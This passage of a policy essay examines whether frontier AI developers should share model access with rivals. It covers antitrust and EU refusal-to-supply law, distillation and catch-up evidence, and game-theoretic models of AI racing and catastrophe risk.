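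But need doesn't explain every choice. Before Glasswing, individual researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, although they had found about 34% of the vulnerabilities in the partners' products, compared with 13% credited to the partners' own teams. According to Mosk, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code found 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and moved to other companies' software. Their move probably improved security elsewhere, but it also shows how early access can change who competes successfully. Individuals can now apply for the lowest tier.

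The first partners may still have an advantage. Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, while newcomers have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the tier below is too restrictive. Newcomers don't qualify just because they operate critical infrastructure.

A deeper objection is that the company with the best model should not decide who can defend a hospital or an electricity network. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which companies succeed, and the American government may put American organisations ahead of foreign ones with a greater need. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be better suited to such work. For now, an organisation that fails to qualify can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

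## When a demand for access is legitimate

A developer refused access could sue or complain to a competition authority. It would probably lose, because American and European courts rarely make a company supply its competitors. Competition law can also discourage leaders from helping rivals voluntarily, since agreements between competitors attract suspicion. A demand can still be fair when no law supports it, and the disputes since 2025 suggest some ways to judge whether it is.

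### American law on refusing to deal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but it doesn't usually require a monopolist to sell to a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor access to its local network. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims* explains that under that decision the Act imposes no general duty to deal with others.

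A rival therefore needs an exception, and the best known comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and wouldn't sell its competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it seemed willing to give up sales in order to weaken a smaller rival. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the Court later placed this case "at or near" the outer boundary of liability. Since *Trinko*, a rival has typically had to show that a dominant company ended an existing, profitable relationship with it, according to Skadden's *Proposed California Antitrust Legislation Could Significantly Broaden State's Antitrust Law* (2026).

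Some lower courts also recognise an exception for essential facilities, meaning resources that competitors can't do without. Lawyers often cite *Otter Tail* (1973), in which the Supreme Court ordered a power company to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to replace it as the local supplier. The company had no engineering reason to refuse. Network Law Review calls the exception troubling and cites Judge Douglas Ginsburg and others, who argue that few technologies, if any, are necessary to compete and that people underestimate what a determined rival can build for itself. The frequent changes of leader on AI indexes support this view.

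Hovenkamp, in the Yale Law Journal, calls the current standard for challenging a refusal to cooperate with rivals "virtually impossible to satisfy". Kanter (2026), who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, is more hopeful. *Antitrust for the AI Era* cites a 2020 appeal in which Comcast argued that the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision had ended such claims. The court disagreed, saying a refusal can still break the law in some circumstances.

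A recent case about Apple more closely resembles a dispute over model access. Apple lets other companies' apps read heart-rate data from its watch through an API. AliveCor, which makes heart-monitoring products, sued after Apple stopped using an older algorithm to produce that data. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the appeals court treated the change as a refusal to deal and ruled for Apple because AliveCor had not established an exception. A developer that loses an API it depends on therefore has no automatic claim.

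Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which officials can enforce from 2027. The April version of the bill let a rival challenge a refusal even if the two companies had never dealt with each other, which would have helped a developer seeking access to a model that had never been sold. But the state Senate later brought the bill closer to federal law and removed direct private lawsuits, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026). A rejected developer would therefore have to persuade public officials to take up its case.

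### European law on refusing to supply

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. The European rule on refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a competitor's home-delivery network. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) apply this rule when a dominant company has developed something solely for its own use. The company asking for access then has to show that:

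- it can't realistically build an equivalent or get one elsewhere
- it needs access to enter the market or stay viable there
- the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from it

A claim for access usually fails if there is a substitute, even a less advantageous one. If the dispute involves intellectual property, the party seeking access generally also has to show that the refusal prevents a new product that customers might want, not just a copy of what the owner already sells.

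The Court of Justice set an easier test for platforms in February 2025. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a dominant company's refusal to give access to its platform can be abusive even when the asker could manage without access. This applies when the company built the platform for others to use and access would make the asker's product more attractive. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, and it may charge a price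 that reflects its costs and leaves it an appropriate benefit.

### Applying the tests to a frontier model

A rival would first have to prove that the leader has enough market power. Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Menlo Ventures figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). American courts usually look for a much larger share before calling a company a monopolist. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) explains that in Europe, dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's share would be at that threshold, though an authority would define the market and measure the shares for itself.

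Prior dealing strengthens the claim of a rival that has lost access to a public model. Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor were all paying customers when a leader withdrew access or announced that it would. Brookings reports that Anthropic blocked xAI in January 2026, after xAI had used Claude through Cursor to help train and test its own model. xAI's position was weaker because it was Cursor's customer and had no comparable relationship with Anthropic. Leaders can also give reasons that the ski company lacked, such as a shortage of chips or an admitted breach of contract.

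Substitutes are a bigger obstacle. In March, Brookings pointed out that a coding company without Claude could switch to similarly capable models from OpenAI or Google, or to a much cheaper Chinese one. Those options may not last, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to exclude competitors. A rival could therefore lose several substitutes at once, though a company that trains its own general-purpose model would still have that one.

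In Europe, much depends on whom the developer built the model for. A public model is more like Android Auto than a private delivery network, because its developer invites others to build on it. The maker of a coding tool that customers like better with Claude in it could therefore use the easier legal test for access. A developer that wants to use Claude to build a replacement for it would be asking the courts to go further. The leading developer could reply that the risk of distillation or misuse makes access insecure.

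An internal model looks more like something a company built for its own use, so the stricter *Bronner* test would probably apply. A rival might argue that the leader meant to sell the model eventually. If that argument failed, the rival would have to show that neither public models nor its own were workable substitutes, which would be very hard today.

Proving that a frontier model is indispensable could become easier if AI speeds up research as much as some forecasters expect. The European Commission notes that the time needed to duplicate something is relevant to whether it is indispensable. A three-month lag is tolerable when both companies work at roughly the same speed, but under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the same lag becomes a ninefold disadvantage by early 2029. A court might then decide that a rival couldn't stay in the market without the leader's model.

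How a leader restricts access also matters under European law. A dominant company can break the rules by imposing unfair conditions that degrade access, such as by not making its terms transparent. If Anthropic had been dominant, its hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5 would have been hard to defend on this ground. Anthropic removed the transparency problem by telling customers about the limits.

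No court or competition authority seems to have decided a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer demanded a competitor's model, and no developer seems to have filed a public complaint asking for such access. The nearest case concerned Meta's new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. On 24 December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms at once so that competing AI chatbots could stay on the service, Network Law Review reports. The chatbot companies already had their own models and wanted access to WhatsApp's users. Still, the order suggests that a European authority may act quickly when a large company shuts out AI competitors.

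### Whether leaders may share with one another

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Testing a competitor's model for safety looks like ordinary research cooperation. A joint pause is legally riskier, because an agreement to produce less is one of the main things antitrust law was written to stop. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) says that a pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily read it as a restriction on output.

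This creates a problem for a technology-sharing bargain. The leader can often license its technology lawfully, but the rival's promise to stop dangerous research restricts output. OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it has a similar weakness. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and Felstead argues that this could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

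*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the main concerns about collaboration between labs. Access to an internal model could show a competitor what the leader will launch and how good it will be. OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. A law that ordered developers to share internal models would avoid much of this risk, because they would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement.

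A proposed class action filed on 18 September 2026 tests how far AI companies can go in coordinating with each other. AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business), alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. They cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say the slowdown reduced the value of what they had paid for. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

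Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their case. But the suit continues, and in November a federal judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported several objections. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thinks they want barriers that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected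 to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows cooperation to prevent catastrophes. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

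Felstead proposes several ways to give companies more certainty:

- **Change the law on research ventures.** A federal statute already gives joint research projects the rule of reason and limits the damages they might owe, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions for specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review.
- **Exempt safety information.** A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules. Congress could extend it to dangers from frontier models.
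- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A new version could explain which safety projects they would leave alone.
- **Review individual plans.** Companies can ask the Justice Department how it views a proposed project before they start.

New guidelines would probably be the quickest of these options to produce for the whole industry. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old ones, so he might support clearer guidance even though he distrusts exemptions. Guidelines and reviews would help with shared tests and safety methods, but a pause would remain legally risky unless Congress changed the law. Customers could also still sue, because guidelines and reviews don't bind courts.

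### What would make a demand fair

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that leading models are now essential infrastructure, like railways and telephone networks. They want to bar model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality, and from cutting off a customer because it competes with them in another business. Their proposal is meant for start-ups that build applications and can't afford to train a frontier model. A competing model developer has a weaker claim because it has chosen to build the same infrastructure. The European Commission recently declined to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts large online platforms, to generative AI.

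When a leader refuses access, a rival's lost profit is a normal result of competition. Harm to the rival's users, or to people who never chose either company, deserves more weight.

If a leader refuses access on the grounds that a use is too dangerous, its refusal is more convincing when it gives up that use itself. Jeremy Howard thought the main weakness of Anthropic's limits on AI research was that Anthropic did not apply them to itself.

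A demand is also harder to justify when less access would be enough. For example, International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

Finally, the asker should be able to protect what it receives and keep to the terms. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners such as SpaceX to make sure they follow its terms and use its models safely. Such contracts give little protection if the leader has good reason to think its partner will ignore them.

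The table shows how these considerations apply to five things a trailing developer might ask for, assuming the developer would pay a reasonable price, as the European court expected Enel to do where appropriate.

| Demand | Who a refusal mainly harms | The leader's own use | Narrower alternative | Can the asker protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use for AI research | The rival, and later its customers | Mostly unrestricted | Public model with published limits | Partly, because distillation is hard to rule out |
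| The weights | The rival | Unrestricted | Use through the leader's service | Only with exceptional security |
| Help with cyber defence | The public, if attackers get in | Fixes its own systems first | Supervised work on the rival's own code | Usually, after security checks |
| Safety techniques | People exposed to the rival's models | Uses them freely | Methods without the full training recipe | Usually little to protect |
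| Continued service for a start-up bought by a rival | The start-up's customers | Keeps the model in its own products | Longer notice, or a ban on storing answers | Depends on the buyer's record |

Trailing developers have the strongest case for access when they need it for cyber defence. Thieves who break into an AI company may steal private conversations or a model they can use to attack others. Defensive work is also narrow enough for the leading developer to supervise. Anthropic has already accepted this argument for companies whose software many people depend on, including Google. A smaller developer can fairly ask for similar help if it meets the same security requirements, even if it has few customers.

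The case for sharing **safety techniques** is nearly as strong. A leader loses little by sharing them, and its own customers benefit if a competitor avoids a serious accident. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The leader can reasonably hold back details that mostly improve performance, but it has less excuse for withholding a warning about a danger it has found.

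**A start-up bought by a rival of its model supplier** can fairly ask for time before it loses access, because its customers chose their tools before the sale and had no say in it. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week, whereas OpenAI proposed to keep serving Cursor for 76 days. Indefinite service is a larger demand. Brookings points out that Anthropic was selling its own coding tool to the customers Windsurf wanted. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to refuse as well as a reason to worry about OpenAI.

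The buyer's record can justify treating two similar start-ups differently, and OpenAI had good reason to distrust SpaceX. But a complete cut-off is hard to justify if the leader can check that the buyer isn't storing the model's answers.

**Unrestricted use for AI research** is the hardest case. If the leader refuses because faster AI research is dangerous in itself, its own research is dangerous too, and a 14-day wait like Anthropic's only postpones the danger. If the leader is worried about careless competitors, it should explain what a careful competitor would have to do.

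Not every rival is entitled to a model without limits. By providing one, the leader would be helping to build a direct replacement for its product, and it can't easily tell research help from distillation. A rival can more reasonably demand that the leader publish its limits and set a standard the rival could meet to have some of them lifted.

A demand for a model's weights is the hardest to justify. A rival can do most of the work it needs through a hosted service, and leaked weights can't be recovered. The rival might want the weights so that the leader can't cut off its access later, but a long contract would address that worry at much lower risk.

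### What has moved leaders

These fairness arguments have influenced access less than one might expect. Public criticism led Anthropic to disclose its limits on AI research, but not to drop them. Criticism seems to work best when a leader can repair its reputation without giving up much. No leader is known to have given a rival an internal model because of such criticism.

Government pressure has worked quickly, though mostly to delay or narrow access, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. An official could use the same influence to help a trailing developer, but would then be choosing between competing companies without a published standard.

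Shared danger has led to more cooperation. For example, Google joined Project Glasswing, and Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models. In each case the recipient got access for a limited purpose, which made it easier for the leader to agree.

Money alone hasn't been enough, since Windsurf was willing to pay and still lost most of its direct supply of Claude. SpaceX, which also had chips to rent out, has kept both Claude and OpenAI's models in its editor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that chips or revenue determined its decision, but a trailing developer with spare computing power probably has a better chance of getting access than one with only a good argument.

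## Does access help rivals catch up, and does it slow the race?

A leader that refuses rivals access to its model assumes that access would help them catch up. Those who favor giving access assume that developers would race less if none of them had exclusive use of a better model. Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the other, since a rival might catch up quickly and then race harder.

### The fast follower

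In Parker Whitfill's scenario, a rival uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and takes the lead cheaply. Whitfill raised this scenario to question a common assumption that self-improving AI would lock in the leader's advantage. Amodei, for example, has argued that such AI could secure America's lead over China.

People who replied to Whitfill suggested several ways to stop a fast follower. Besides keeping its best model internal, the leader could limit how much outsiders use the models it sells, which might work because running many AI researchers may take a lot of chips. The leader could also hide some of the output, as OpenAI does when it conceals the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it. Someone who stole the weights would get around all of these measures.

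Usage limits work better against research help than against distillation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of answers from its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, that much text would cost $160,000. A cap low enough to prevent such a purchase would also restrict many large business customers.

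However, the rival still needs the chips to train GPT-9, even if GPT-8 spares it much of the research.

### How much depends on chips

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

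ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures a company's own methods and data, its "secret sauce", and the remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. That is a rise of 2.5 on the left-hand side of the equation. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which accounts for 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies' own methods only 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues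 attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute.

Methods matter much more for smaller models. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as the typical small developer, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency also varied widely within each company. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

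The differences in efficiency look smaller among large models from major developers. The study's estimates imply that OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the two differed at all. A trailing developer with plenty of chips and weaker methods therefore has the most to gain from a leader's help. SpaceX, which has enough chips to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, fits that description better than Moonshot.

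The data end before AI did much AI research, so they can't measure the help that rivals now want most. They also leave out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these, compute became less important at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The researchers had to use outside estimates of compute for the big closed models, though dropping those models didn't change the overall pattern. The developer term also includes the use of "teacher models", so it mixes what a company invented with what it learned from someone else's model.

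### Copying methods and copying answers

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI examined whether developers that spend so much less can catch up. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute matters as much as before.

Breakthroughs spread quickly, even without access to the original. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar one. The team knew the broad design but not the detailed architecture or training methods. Its system scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and may have used half as much compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch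 AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had needed only about two weeks after the announcement to do so.

Leaders also copy their followers, especially those that publish their models. A follower has to start a new training run, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

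Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that it can make training several times as efficient, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Under the equation above, if the leader scores 80%, a rival with equal methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 65%. A fivefold efficiency gain from distillation would raise the rival's score to 76%, reducing the gap from 15 points to 4.

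That calculation covers a single test, and the results of distillation vary. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a fairly large model trained on its answers scored 62%, and a very small one scored 34%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse on others.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) credits constant distillation from the best closed models with "a large portion" of open models' ability to keep up. But Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. A rival then needs practice environments and the chips to run them, and the leader's answers can't fully replace either. Public code and automatic checks also help followers in programming, and Chinese developers openly build on one another's work. Lambert expects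 the best open models to stay six to nine months behind.

As AI does more of the research, using a leader's model for that work might become more valuable to rivals than copying its answers. But there are no good measurements yet of how much a trailing developer gains from using the model this way.

### Where trailing developers improve

Arena's user ratings show trailing developers catching up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed ratings of 12 developers' models from March 2024 to September 2026. Each extra 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding or maths went with 4.8 points more improvement in that category when it next released a model.

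The field has also moved closer together. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Companies still had different strengths. Cohere, for example, was relatively strong in creative writing throughout.

Copying could explain these results, but so could the fact that a weak skill is easier to improve than a strong one. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim, and their data don't record which developers used a competitor's model. The narrowing is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models' average lag grew from three months to four. Voters may not notice differences that harder tests detect.

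Cut-offs are a better test of the effect of access, because they change access without changing the rival's chips or staff. OpenAI lost its general use of Claude in August 2025, and its GPT-5.2 was narrowly first on the Artificial Analysis index the following January. OpenAI, a rich developer with a strong model of its own, evidently didn't need Claude to take the lead, though it might have done so sooner with Claude.

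The question would be nearly settled if a developer gained or lost access to a leader's best model on a known date, kept roughly the same compute, and then saw its lag behind the leader change by months relative to similar developers whose access stayed the same. A rival could also run its own experiment by giving the leader's model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and comparing how much each half reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If the two halves did about equally well, leaders would have little reason to fear ordinary research use.

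### A model of the race

The evidence on racing is almost entirely theoretical. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers during the "takeoff period", which runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5% of the compute, and the rest is used to serve customers.

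A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start makes a developer's odds of beating a rival to it 2.5 times as high.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so it reduces the danger. Gan calculates the smallest reduction for which a developer would accept one more month of delay:

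N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures their impatience. κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds, 7.5%, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value, 0.5. The first term is 0.75%. It contains N because each developer gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds. The second term, 7.5%, is the gain from taking the prize from another developer.

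The total is about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, the required reduction would be only r, or 0.25%, because arriving together gives nobody an advantage. Gan's results for several cases are:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
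| A head start doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets a common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. By itself, removing the contest for the prize lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If each developer first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the 69-point reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

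Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research and sets the value of a head start high enough to make them do so, so the importance of the contest is partly an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% are also judgements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The results are useful for comparing incentives but much less useful as forecasts.

The model also gives limited support for refusing access in order to slow down later. When one of the three developers alone cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

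### Sharing everything and sharing a model

In another version of the model, every developer publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, so they all work from the same frontier, nobody can get ahead, and there is no race. When one developer does more research, everyone reaches the goal sooner and everyone's danger rises in the same proportion, so that developer has no reason to ignore the danger. Developers then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule.

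Gan lists three reasons why real publication would fall short: a delay gives the publisher a head start, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read the results too. Internal model transparency would fall even further short, because a rival could run the leader's model but not see the research behind it. The leader could still use that research to finish the next model first. Such access would probably make a head start less valuable without removing it, as in the table's second row.

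Several side effects could cancel the benefit. For example, access might keep an extra developer in the race. With four developers instead of three, the reduction in danger that each demands rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. By Gan's formula, access would have to make a head start about a quarter less valuable to offset the fourth developer.

Access could also speed up everyone's research. When Gan shortened the full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 12 and kept the value of a head start the same, developers spent the maximum of 95% on research and finished in just over 9 months. The model doesn't include developers using one another's AI, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

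The three developers in Gan's model also start level, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize when they share everything. A company already ahead would give up better odds by sharing, so it would have to be compelled or compensated. Developers in the model also choose their pace once and can't react to a rival's progress, and their supply of chips grows whatever they decide. If access made speed less profitable, real companies might order fewer chips, which would slow the race more than Gan estimates.

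### Learning how close a rival is

Using a competitor's internal model also reveals how good it is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how such knowledge affects safety. In the paper's model, two states each start with some level of capability and decide how much of it to give up for safety. The state with the better remaining performance is more likely to win. A race is "decisive" when a small advantage in performance makes winning much more likely.

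Information can help or harm. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the result is no longer in much doubt. Those that learn they are close cut back on safety to get in front. In a very decisive race, the leader's level of safety is

gap ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad it is to lose to the other side. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster if the leader wins. Narrow the gap to 0.09 and the safety level falls to 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The laggard is more careless still.

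The space race and the missile race of the 1950s illustrate the two effects. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. The United States also built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have slowed that race.

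Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when developers know their rivals' capabilities, unless a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. In Gan's calibration, a two-month head start improves a developer's odds by only 16%, so openness would probably make the race safer. But if AI speeds up research as sharply as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a two-month lead could improve the odds much more, and rivals who learn they are close could become reckless.

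Access also changes the gap between leader and laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. They concluded that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Helping such a laggard catch up could therefore lead it to deploy the technology before it is safe.

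Access may affect the race differently between bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Helping a very hostile laggard could then make it less desperate, but it would also give the laggard a stronger model, a risk few leaders would accept. A technology-sharing bargain like Stafford and Trager's also depends on the gap, so access that keeps narrowing it could upset a working deal.

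Greater openness would make a joint slowdown easier to maintain. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Giving access to an inspector instead of a competitor might work just as well for this purpose, and the leader wouldn't have to help its rival's research.

### Has a closer race been a slower one?

Recent evidence suggests that developers don't slow down just because their rivals are closer. While the gaps on Arena shrank, the top score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by about 14 points a year, and METR estimated that Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled. But investment and chip supplies also grew over the same period, so the race might have been even faster with wider gaps.

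The Chinese developers that publish their models and methods are the closest example of a shared frontier. Lambert describes the field of open models as "brutally competitive", which suggests that sharing may not calm a race. But Gan's result requires everyone at the frontier to share, and these companies are also chasing closed American models, whose developers don't share with them.

In a better test, two leading developers would give each other access to their internal models for a year and let auditors see how they use their chips. If both then spent a smaller share of compute on capability research than before, while similar companies outside the arrangement didn't, access would have slowed them. If the share stayed the same or rose, that would seriously weaken the main argument for serving rivals.
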